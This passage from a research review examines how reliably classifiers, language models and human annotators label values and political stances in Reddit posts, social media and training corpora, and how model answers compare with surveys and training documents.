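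To test the stance classifier, two readers labelled 200 posts and comments, 20 per value, as positive, negative, or neutral/unrelated. The relevance classifier had flagged all of them with high confidence. The readers' kappa was 0.47, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The stance classifier's F1 against the agreed labels was 0.72, counting only the items labelled positive or negative. On a real forum, the classifier also gives a stance to posts that have none, so its scores there are probably less accurate than 0.72 suggests.

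Irony is one source of error. The classifier labelled a joke tip as favourable to conformity. The tip was to reverse past speed cameras so that the police would have to pay back your fines.

The two readers had both worked on the project, but their agreement varied a lot between values. Kappa was 0.77 for hedonism and stimulation and 0.67 for tradition, but only 0.26 for universalism and −0.27 for self-direction, which is worse than chance. Twenty items per value is too few for exact comparisons, but a developer still has more reason to trust a stance label for tradition than one for self-direction. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, as Epstein and colleagues argue about value expression in general.

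### What the labels show

Most of the relevance results make sense. r/resumes ranks high for achievement, r/climatechange for universalism and r/Petloss for benevolence. The forums with the most value-laden text overall include r/changemyview and r/Abortiondebate, while r/crystalgrowing and r/whatsthisfish have some of the least.

Similar subreddits also get similar labels. Borenstein and colleagues matched each subreddit with the one that had the closest description, and separately with the one that shared the most users. In both cases, the labels had an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for random pairs, on a scale where 1 means the same profile. This could be because people with the same values gather in the same places, or because the classifiers respond to topics. Two investing forums would probably both score high for power and achievement because they constantly mention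 money, even if their members wanted it for very different reasons.

The stance results are harder to interpret. r/religion and r/atheism are both highly relevant to tradition, and both have a negative average stance towards it. This is unsurprising for r/atheism, but r/religion is for discussing religion in general, so it may attract critics as well as believers, and posts about religious people breaking their own rules could lower its score further. The classifier doesn't seem to score all religious text negatively, since r/Bible, r/OrthodoxChristianity and r/AskAPriest are among the ten subreddits most favourable to tradition. A developer who chose r/religion for its name could easily get text that doesn't represent believers' views.

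Some of the other extreme scores look like mistakes. The ten subreddits most favourable to benevolence include four about software: r/freebsd, r/nextjs, r/NixOS and r/ansible. The programming forums r/rust and r/haskell are among the ten most favourable to security, perhaps because programmers there talk about safe code. Forums like these may have very few posts that pass the relevance threshold, and the averaging formula sets no minimum. If only four of a forum's 1,000 posts pass, one mislabelled post can change the average from +0.5 to 0.

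At least six of the ten subreddits that the classifier rates most hostile to conformity are about rappers, including r/LilDurk, r/freddiegibbs and r/Gunna. Their members may quote lyrics about crime, or may really dislike conformity. The classifier may also mislabel slang and African American Language, which are probably rare in its training examples. Nobody has checked which of these explains the scores. If mislabelling does, filtering by stance would remove much the same writing that C4's blocklist removed.

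### Comparison with surveys

Borenstein and colleagues also compared their labels for the relevance of tradition in the subreddits of the 50 US states with surveys of the states' general populations. Tradition tended to be more relevant in the subreddits of more religious states (a correlation of 0.63) and more conservative states (0.55).

The correlation is substantial, but it is based on relevance rather than stance. Someone in Alabama who complains every week about the influence of the churches raises the state's score as much as someone who praises them. The result therefore shows that the subreddits reflect how prominent religion is in each state, not that the people who write there are traditional. The comparison also covers only one of the ten values, tradition, which may be the easiest to detect because words like "church" and "Bible" are clear signs of it.

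The comparison between countries covers all ten values. The team found subreddits for 41 of the 49 populations in a large international values survey, kept posts in the main local language, and translated them into English with Google Translate. They sampled up to 2,000 posts and 2,000 comments per country and dropped countries with fewer than 250 items, leaving 32 countries. For each value, they compared the countries' ranking on Reddit with their ranking in the survey.

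The ten correlations averaged −0.03, ranging from −0.31 for benevolence to 0.22 for tradition. With 32 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, and none did. A moderate relationship could still exist for a single value, since the plausible range for tradition is roughly −0.1 to 0.5. But if the labels tracked national values at all well, most of the correlations would be clearly positive, and four are −0.12 or lower.

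Translation could explain some of this. Google Translate may lose irony, slang or the connotations of a religious phrase, and the classifiers were trained mainly on American examples. The team checked a sample of the translations and found them satisfactory, but an accurate translation can still lose the cues that a classifier relies on. When Kiesel and colleagues added Chinese arguments to their dataset, they corrected the machine translations by hand and still doubted that this would be enough for a larger collection. The state comparison needed no translation, which fits this explanation, but it also differed in other ways, so it can't show whether translation was responsible. A direct test would be to have native speakers label a few hundred posts in the original language and compare their labels with the classifier's.

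The people who write on Reddit also differ from those who answer surveys, as Borenstein and colleagues suggest. Van der Meer and colleagues warn that Reddit data lean towards Western, educated and fairly wealthy people. A Reddit user in Peru may have more in common with one in Poland than with most other Peruvians. If so, the national forums would resemble one another much more than the countries do, and small chance differences in topic could determine how the forums rank.

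Current events probably affect relevance scores too. The data come from 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, and r/ukraine is among the 30 subreddits most relevant to security. Ukrainians had reason to write about security that year, whether or not it was one of their lasting priorities. Relevance measures how often a subject comes up, and people may say little about a value they hold strongly but take for granted.

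Posts and survey answers can differ even when they come from the same people and nothing is translated. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, compared the survey answers of 1,129 people with the opinions that human readers inferred from their tweets. The readers identified most of the people who were for or against each of four subjects, but they also assigned opinions to some people who hadn't reported them. Joseph and colleagues attribute the differences to people changing their minds, to tweets and surveys measuring slightly different things, and to mistakes by both the readers and the respondents. The study covered opinions on particular subjects, not values, but it suggests that translation and demographics are unlikely to explain all the differences between posts and survey answers.

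Van der Meer and colleagues tried to measure individuals' values more directly. They built value profiles for about 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments, assuming that people mention most often the values they care about most. They then tested whether users who disagreed with each other had less similar profiles. Only 6 of 100 tests supported this, and most favoured no difference. When the team replaced one profile in each pair with the questionnaire answers of 26 recruited people, most of the tests were inconclusive. The profiles may be inaccurate, or people with the same values may disagree as often as people with different ones. Either way, the study gives little reason to treat frequent mentions of a value as evidence that a person holds it.

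How much the failed country comparison matters depends on why it failed and what a developer wants the labels for. If translation or classifier errors caused the failure, the labels don't describe the text properly and are a poor basis for choosing it, at least outside English. If it failed because Reddit users don't represent their countries, the labels may still describe the text quite well, which is what matters for predicting what a model will learn from it. In either case, a developer shouldn't use a country's subreddits, or their value labels, as a substitute for asking its people.

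### Starting from what communities upvote

In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026) derived a list of values from the comments themselves, whereas Borenstein and colleagues started with ten values and looked for them in the text. They took 16,000 comments from 80 popular subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, all with scores in the top 5% for their subreddit. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o each comment, the message it replied to and a description of the subreddit, and asked for up to three keywords explaining why people had upvoted the comment. The model could also answer "N/A" to indicate that the comment didn't deserve its votes. Software then grouped similar keywords, and the researchers corrected the groups by hand. This produced 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022, counting "N/A" as one in each year.

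Humour and being relatable were among the values of at least three quarters of the subreddits in both years. GPT-4o found humour in 42% of all the comments and being relatable in 48%. In 2022, r/legaladvice was the only subreddit without humour among its values. Other values were much less widespread; resilience, for example, appeared in seven subreddits, including r/UpliftingNews and r/socialism.

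Many of these would not count as values in Schwartz's sense. Conciseness, for example, is a quality of a comment rather than a goal that guides someone's life. But a model trained on the text could learn such habits too, and the ten Schwartz labels would miss them. If GPT-4o labelled the post about the blue door "humorous" and "concise", those labels would be useful for describing how people write in r/HOA, but not for determining whether they like rules.

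The method uses votes as a sign of approval, so it comes closer to measuring endorsed values than a stance score does. It also takes into account the message each comment replies to. Its main weakness is that GPT-4o had to explain why comments succeeded but was given only successful ones. Unpopular comments may be just as funny or relatable, in which case these qualities don't explain the votes. Goyal and colleagues say that their findings describe popular comments and don't establish why people upvoted them. Two people checked 160 of the comments and found that 77% of the values GPT-4o had listed were present. They didn't measure how many it had missed.

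In a separate part of the study, Goyal and colleagues compared popular with less popular comments. They used existing classifiers to score both groups for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, and combined the three scores into one. In 76% of the subreddits with a statistically significant result in 2016, and 82% in 2022, comments with higher combined scores were less likely to be highly upvoted. A corpus builder who keeps only popular comments may therefore end up with less friendly text from many forums, although a minimum of ten upvotes is a much weaker filter than the top 5%.

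Schwartz's fixed list makes communities easier to compare, because every subreddit gets a score for the same ten values. With an open list, the categories depend on the sample and on how the researchers group the keywords. The group's follow-up, *VASTU* (2026), combines the two approaches by giving language models Schwartz's framework to help them predict which comments a community will upvote.

GPT-4o's own preferences also affected the results. It answered "N/A" for 135 of the 16,000 comments, most often because it classed them as offensive or as personal attacks. The communities had ranked all 135 in their top 5%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that post-training made GPT-4o unlikely to say anything good about such material. These omissions are few, but they bias the list against values that the communities rewarded and GPT-4o treated as objectionable.

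## Tests of value labels against human readers and community votes

When Borenstein and colleagues tested their stance classifier, two readers labelled each post, discussed their disagreements and settled on one label. This common practice assumes that every post has a correct label. If some posts have no such label, a classifier's score depends partly on who the readers were.

### How far readers agree

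Epstein and colleagues tested this assumption on posts from the social network X. They recruited 281 users who resembled the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and collected the posts in their feeds. The team used GPT-4o to remove posts that were explicit or hard to understand, and deliberately included many that seemed to express the rarer values. Then 1,079 American raters, who had completed some training and passed a short test, rated 30 posts each, producing 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post.

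Each annotation gives a post a score from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 refined Schwartz values. Epstein and colleagues compared two raters by calculating Spearman's correlation between the raters' 19 scores for the same post. They did the same for several models.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without adaptation | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
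| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on human ratings | 0.294 |
| A model personalized to the rater | 0.334 |

A correlation of 0.201 between two people is low, but Epstein and colleagues call the measure extremely conservative. Most of the scores are zeros, so small differences have a large effect on the correlation. Suppose one reader gives a post 1 for caring, another gives it 1 for humility, and both give 0 for everything else. They agree on 17 of the 19 values and differ by one point on the other two, yet their correlation is about −0.06. If both readers give 0 for every value, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the comparison is left out of the average. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models with people than for judging how much people agree in absolute terms.

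On the seven-point scale, an individual's score differed from the mean score of the post's other raters by an average of 1.1 points. The gap was largest for humility and caring, at 1.6 points, and smallest for personal security, at 0.4. But raters rarely saw personal security in any post, so much of their agreement about it came from scoring it zero.

Some of the disagreements are easy to understand, and neither rater was obviously careless. One post warned that a solar storm was about to hit the Earth. One rater thought the author was kind to share the information, while another wrote about the beauty of the northern lights and saw humility and a love of nature. Another post described an American football player thanking his fourth-grade teacher. One rater focused on gratitude towards people who help us, and another on the player's success.

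How strongly raters held a value also predicted how likely they were to see it in a post for 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and societal security. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold. Republicans were more likely to see hedonism, stimulation, humility, concern for nature and both kinds of self-direction. A developer who hired labellers mainly from one party could therefore get different labels for the same corpus. The raters were all American, so we can't tell from this study how much more people from different countries would disagree.

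### Agreeing with the average reader

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o agreed with people less than they agreed with one another. Epstein and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the average ratings of 600 posts on which raters had agreed unusually closely. The fine-tuned model matched an individual's ratings about as well as the average of eight or more other people did. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar result for another model-based labeller on 4,503 posts from the same collection. Its typical error against the consensus was 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for human raters.

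These results don't mean that the models judge posts better than people do. Suppose five readers score a post 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4 for humility. A model that gives it a 2 matches the average exactly, so it does better on this measure than the four readers who miss the average by two points, even though only one reader gave the same score as the model.

The personalized model addresses this problem by predicting each rater's answers separately. Every rater answered 25 extra questions, each about how strongly one post reflected one value. Epstein and colleagues had chosen these questions in a smaller study because they captured most of the ways people disagreed. A second model used each person's 25 answers to adjust the fine-tuned model's predictions for other posts, which raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334.

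The improvement suggests that some differences between readers are stable, because people's answers to 25 questions would not help predict how they read other posts if they disagreed only out of carelessness. The improvement is modest, though, and part of it may come from the larger training set, since the second model learned from ratings of 3,000 posts and the fine-tuning had used 600. Epstein and colleagues tested the second model on new posts but not on new people, so it may work less well for raters who were not in its training data.

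### Predicting what a community will upvote

Community votes offer a different kind of test from paid raters, who are usually outsiders to the communities whose posts they read. *VASTU* uses 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, including r/AskHistorians and r/DestinyTheGame. Half had scores in the top 5% for their subreddit, and half were below the 70th percentile. The task was to tell the high-scoring comments from the rest.

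The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen popular comment a higher score than a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ranking the least toxic comments highest | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the subreddit's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
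| Small language models, fine-tuned and given the same context | 0.70–0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a text classifier, trained on all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately on each subreddit | 0.74 |

Training on examples clearly worked better than instructions alone. With a plain prompt, the models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities had valued. The team read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short jokes, shared references and casual swearing. It seemed to apply a general standard for good comments, although the communities valued different things. Polite and supportive language was the best sign of approval in the advice forums, but it counted slightly against a comment in the gaming, science and politics forums.

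The team also prompted models to consider which Schwartz values a comment expressed and whether they fitted the community's priorities. This made little difference to AUROC, which went from 0.58 to 0.60 for GPT-4o, from 0.53 to 0.57 for GPT-5-mini, and from 0.56 to 0.55 for GPT-4o-mini. Prompts that used Schwartz's values or asked for step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of missed comments by nearly 30 percentage points. But since AUROC barely changed, the models must have done this mainly by answering "yes" more often, which also meant accepting more unpopular comments.

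It makes sense that Schwartz's values help so little. A comment in r/personalfinance that recommends building up savings expresses security, but it may get no votes if twenty people have already given the same advice. A developer therefore can't use value labels alone to find out which values a community endorses.

Upvotes are also an imperfect measure of those values. Early comments get more attention, and people tend to follow earlier votes. No model can detect these effects from the text of a comment, and *VASTU* gives no human score, so it is hard to tell how much better than 0.74 a model could do. The task is also easier than sorting a real forum, because it leaves out the comments between the 70th and 95th percentiles. The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017. The prompted models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so a current model might do much better, although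 GPT-5-mini, the newest one tested, usually did worse than GPT-4o.

### Labelling unfamiliar text

ModernBERT had an advantage because it was trained on comments from the same subreddits it was tested on. A developer with a web crawl has no labelled examples from most of the communities in it. Van der Meer and colleagues had already found that a classifier trained on one collection of value-laden text did no better than a simple word list when tested on another. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this problem across 16 datasets and four theories of morals and values.

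Their clearest evidence concerns moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on up to 30,000 labelled tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments, then tested it on four other kinds of text. The original model with a simple prompt did best in 12 of 20 comparisons. Fine-tuning on only 50 or 300 examples often made the model worse.

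The results for Schwartz's values are similar. On a set of chatbot answers to provocative questions, two fine-tuned models did best on material like their training examples, but prompted models did better on new material, with an accuracy of 0.87. Chen and colleagues also tested prompted models on ValueNet, one of the collections that Borenstein and colleagues used for training. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, chose correctly between "supports", "opposes" and "unrelated" 64% of the time.

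This doesn't contradict *VASTU*, because fine-tuning helps when the labelled examples come from the same source as the text being sorted, and a good prompt may be safer when they don't. A developer could prompt a model to label the whole corpus and hire readers to check a sample from each large community.

Chen and colleagues also found that models did better when one prompt covered all the categories together. On Reddit comments, this raised F1 for authority from 0.21 to 0.43. Moral categories overlap, so the label for one gives some information about the others. Borenstein and colleagues' classifier labels each value separately, so it may lose some of this information.

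Labelling single sentences is difficult even without a change of domain. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested models on sentences from news articles and political manifestos, about half of which express no value. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 19 values, which counts rare values as much as common ones. Their best system, a small trained classifier that received the surrounding document and short notes about the values, scored only 0.314. The best prompted model, with 123 billion parameters, scored 0.241. No system reached an F1 of 0.18 for humility, independent thought or avoiding upsetting others.

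Adding the surrounding document raised the small classifier's macro-F1 from 0.260 to 0.285 without notes, but it didn't reliably help the prompted models. Labels for Reddit replies might improve in the same way. Using broader categories also helps. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), Yeste and Rosso combined the 19 values into eight overlapping groups and got macro-F1 scores between 0.42 and 0.58 for pairs of opposing groups. Conservation was easier to detect than openness to change, at 0.50 against 0.34, probably in part because it was more than twice as common. Neither study tested its classifiers on other kinds of text, such as forum posts.

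Some of the difficulty may come from the labels. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) says that a separate team labelled each language in this collection, following shared guidelines. The French and English teams found a value in 30% of sentences, while the Hebrew team found one in 86%. The texts differ too, but Hebrew news and manifestos seem unlikely to express values nearly three times as often. A classifier trained on all the languages together therefore learns from teams that probably disagreed about what counts as a value.

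### Newer models and neighbouring values

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested more recent models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Each model had to name the main value in each text. The 20 models that reliably gave usable answers were right 68.3% of the time on average. The best, a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, was right 85.9% of the time. Two people who labelled the same texts chose the same value for 62.4% of them (kappa 0.58).

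The answers counted as right came from two other language models, so the results don't show that Gemma 4 is better than people at this task. Chetvergov and colleagues kept a text only if both of those models had chosen the same value, which happened for about a third of the texts they compared. This removed many of the ambiguous cases and may have favoured models that read texts as those two do. The human check is still reassuring, since at least one of the two people agreed with the chosen label for 95% of the texts. On the 611 texts where both people agreed with it, the tested models' average accuracy rose only slightly, to 70.6%, so ambiguity doesn't explain most of their errors.

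In about half of these errors, the models confused neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, twice the share expected from their general preferences for certain labels. For 89% of the texts, the expected value was among the model's top three choices. But the confusions often went in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, treating demands for equal treatment of everyone as kindness, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They also labelled tradition as conformity far more often than the reverse. Errors like these don't cancel out when a developer adds up labels over a corpus.

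Every text in this test had exactly one main value, and the models couldn't answer "none", so a model could score well and still assign values to real forum posts that express none.

### Noise or real differences

Researchers disagree about what to do when readers give different labels to the same text. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides this disagreement into noise, which comes from things like inattention and unclear instructions, and signal, which arises when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Researchers should average out noise or fix the instructions, but averaging out signal destroys information about how different people understand a text.

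Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, take an approach close to the noise view. They analysed more than 250,000 labels for moral foundations in tweets, news and Reddit comments. Their statistical model assumes that each text has a true label that nobody can observe directly, and estimates both that label and how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. If *π*ₖ is the share of texts in category *k*, and annotator *j* gives the label *y*ⱼ to texts in that category with probability *θ*ⱼ(*y*ⱼ | *k*), then

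P(true label is *k*) ∝ *π*ₖ × ∏ⱼ *θ*ⱼ(*y*ⱼ | *k*).

Suppose 20% of texts express care, and each of three annotators flags half of those texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If one annotator flags a text and two don't, the odds that it expresses care are (0.2/0.8) × (0.5/0.05) × (0.5/0.95)² = 0.69, a probability of 41%. With two flags, the probability is 93%. A majority vote would ignore a single flag, but this method treats it as fairly strong evidence because each annotator misses half of the texts that express care.

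By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the top 25% of annotators. People missed 53% of the moral content on average and the models missed 19%, but the models had a higher false alarm rate (16%, against 10% for people). An independent expert reviewed some posts where a model had found much more moral content than the annotators, and usually agreed with the model.

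The calculation assumes that true labels exist, so it can't show that they do. One post asked whether France's President Macron should get rid of Algeria's dictator. Claude labelled it as expressing care, fairness and authority, but no annotator found anything moral in it. Skorski and Landowska count this as a human error. A reader could reasonably object that the post is about foreign policy and that Claude inferred the moral concern.

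There is better evidence that noise matters. In Epstein and colleagues' study, an individual's agreement with the consensus rose as more people contributed to it, as expected if averaging removes mistakes. Annotators can also agree closely in some settings. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.75 between two annotators on whether a text contains a Schwartz value, and 0.81 when they also labelled its stance. However, two people working closely together may have learned each other's habits, which a third might not share.

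The improvement from averaging is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging cancels out stable personal differences as well as careless errors, provided the differences point in various directions. If half the readers always see humility in a reminder about hidden disabilities and half never do, a large group will give a steady average that every reader disagrees with. A better test would be to have the same people rate the same posts again a few weeks later, when careless answers would change but most settled readings would stay the same.

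People's own values, party and earlier answers helped predict their ratings, which is evidence that the differences between them are real. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) also cites support from another language task. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people whether one sentence follows from another and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. It would be surprising if people kept disagreeing about a question of logic but not about values.

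In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) looked for causes of disagreement between annotators in features of the texts, such as length, emotional language and irony. These features explained about 18% of the variation in disagreement over moral foundations in tweets and 10% in Reddit posts, but only 3% for human values in arguments. Longer and more complex texts generally produced more disagreement. The remaining variation could come from differences between annotators, carelessness, or features the study didn't measure. The datasets had no information about the annotators, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

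Both kinds of disagreement are probably present, and their proportions may differ from value to value. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method that removes the labels of unreliable annotators while keeping systematic differences between groups. The method needs some information about who the annotators are, which many value datasets don't record. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns against treating low agreement as proof of bad data, and recommends reporting how widely the labels vary as well as how often annotators agree.

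For a developer, this would mean keeping the spread of readers' scores for each post as well as the average. Falk and Lapesa found that a small classifier predicted the spread of human labels better when trained on the full spread than when trained on majority votes, so a classifier can keep some of this information when it labels new text.

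## Observational studies linking models' answers to people and to training documents

A value label describes a text but doesn't show whether a model trained on that text will favour the same values. Developers who select data by label are relying on that connection. Researchers can look for it without training a new model. They can give an existing model survey questions and see whose answers its own resemble, or compare its answers with the documents in its training corpus. Neither method changes the training data, so establishing what caused the answers requires the training experiments covered later.

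### Models and survey respondents

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of people who chose it, both in the whole population and in 60 groups, such as Democrats and people over 65.

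Their measure allows for the order of the options. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that answers "not at all". The Wasserstein distance *W* is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one set of answers into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. For a question with *N* options, the score is

1 − *W* / (*N* − 1),

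averaged over all the questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose 40% of people choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. A model that always gives the most popular answer has a *W* of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, and scores 0.67. A model that gives every option 25% has a *W* of 0.5, and scores 0.83. A model with no preference among the options can therefore score as more representative than one that always gives the most popular answer.

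None of the nine models matched the American public as well as even the least typical of the 60 groups did. Most matched it about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The base models came closest to people with moderate politics and lower incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and better off. Here are the scores for one model of each kind:

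| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble one another because they learned from similar snapshots of the internet. The groups that the post-trained models match most closely also resemble the workers who, according to OpenAI, had rated answers for an earlier model. Almost none of those workers were over 65, one of the groups that every model matched poorly.

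The scores are only weak evidence that base models reflect the opinions found on the web and that post-trained models reflect those of the raters.

The differences between groups are small, about 0.03 for davinci. A base model that spreads its probability fairly evenly will also come closest to whichever group has the most varied answers, whatever those answers are. The post-trained text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, such as approval of Joe Biden, which lowers its score with every group. Its poor match with the public therefore comes partly from overconfidence rather than from unusual opinions.

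In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison between countries. They put 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey to one of Anthropic's post-trained models. Their similarity score, 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 1 when two sets of answers are identical and 0 when they have no option in common. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order of the options.

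The model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its pretraining text was in English, and North Americans had supplied most of the human feedback, so either could explain the similarity. But the model's answers could differ widely even from those of people in the most similar countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

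Asking the model how someone from Russia would respond brought its answers closer to those of Russians overall, but sometimes produced a caricature. For example, it gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, a view held by about 31% of Russians. When the questions were in Russian but didn't mention the country, the model's answers were still closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian opinion.

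More recent studies also find that models represent national differences poorly. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of almost every cultural scale and differed markedly from the survey results. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models from different regions rate political figures, and finds that regional divisions largely follow language divisions. A model's region affects its training text, the languages it supports and the moderation rules its developer applies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text.

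Some models may not have a stable position to compare with anyone's. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains 115,000 pairs of prompts built from Wikipedia's accounts of controversies. One prompt might ask a model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are beneficial. A score of 100 means the model took the same position both times, and 0 means it completely reversed itself. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and GPT-5's chat model scored 19. Refusing both prompts also counts as consistent, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 7% of prompts, so refusals explain little of its score.

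A low score means that a survey-style question could be a poor guide to what the model tells someone who asks a leading question. The model may still have default values, because the prompts ask for an argument and a helpful assistant may simply supply one.

### The effect of question format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that these survey results depend too much on how researchers ask the questions. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 of the questions that Durmus and colleagues had collected. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. That is about a third of a step on a four-point scale. An earlier study, *Questioning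 the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), found that the position and letter of an option affected models' answers to most questions. Small models were especially likely to choose whichever option had the letter A.

Leaving out a neutral option can also make a model appear to have a preference. Other researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they made the model choose between countries, but when they added "no preference" as an option, the model chose it in every comparison.

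This objection matters most for close comparisons. If a model's answers are slightly nearer to Canadian opinion than to Australian opinion, a change of format could easily reverse the order. Such a change is less likely to close the gap between 1% and 41% on the question about democracy and the economy. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different prompts and reordered options, and report that their results held. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited set of cases, and they don't claim that survey comparisons are worthless. But their results suggest that researchers should ask every question in many forms before drawing conclusions about whose opinions a model has.

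### Models and their training documents

Even a reliable match with a group of people wouldn't show where a model got its opinions. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) compared models' political leanings with both survey responses and training documents, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. The models' leanings strongly matched those of their training data but did not correlate strongly with survey respondents' opinions. We would expect this result if the models learned from the documents and not from the respondents.

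*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) covered a wider range of issues. The researchers chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families with largely separate corpora. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

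| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
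| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, although more than 90% of documents are neutral. The post-training data contain less political text, but that text is more lopsided. Some of it is probably a chatbot's replies to offensive requests, since one common topic has keywords such as "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful".

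To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues looked at eight policy issues. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, decided whether each document supported or opposed a policy. If *S* documents support it and *O* oppose it, the stance score is

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*).

RefinedWeb has 839 documents in favour of more environmental protection and 217 against, so its score is (839 − 217) / (839 + 217) = 0.59. The score ranges from −1 to +1 and does not depend on the total number of documents, so a corpus with eight documents in favour and two against would score almost the same.

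To measure the models' own stances, the team used 239 statements about proposals such as free childcare, taken from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They put each statement in six wordings and 12 prompts and sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. This deals with much of Khan and colleagues' objection, because the effect of any one wording should largely average out.

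The data's eight scores correlated with the model's eight scores at 0.91 to 0.96 for the stages of Olmo 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia. The average was 0.88, but five of the seven comparisons involved Olmo 3.

### What the correlation can support

With only eight issues, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2 and from −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia. Pythia's interval includes zero, so its result isn't statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's many invalid answers.

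The scores for two of the corpora, calculated from the published counts, point to a bigger problem:

| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| More social welfare | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
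| Restrictive financial policy | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy (such as deregulation) | −0.49 | −0.47 |

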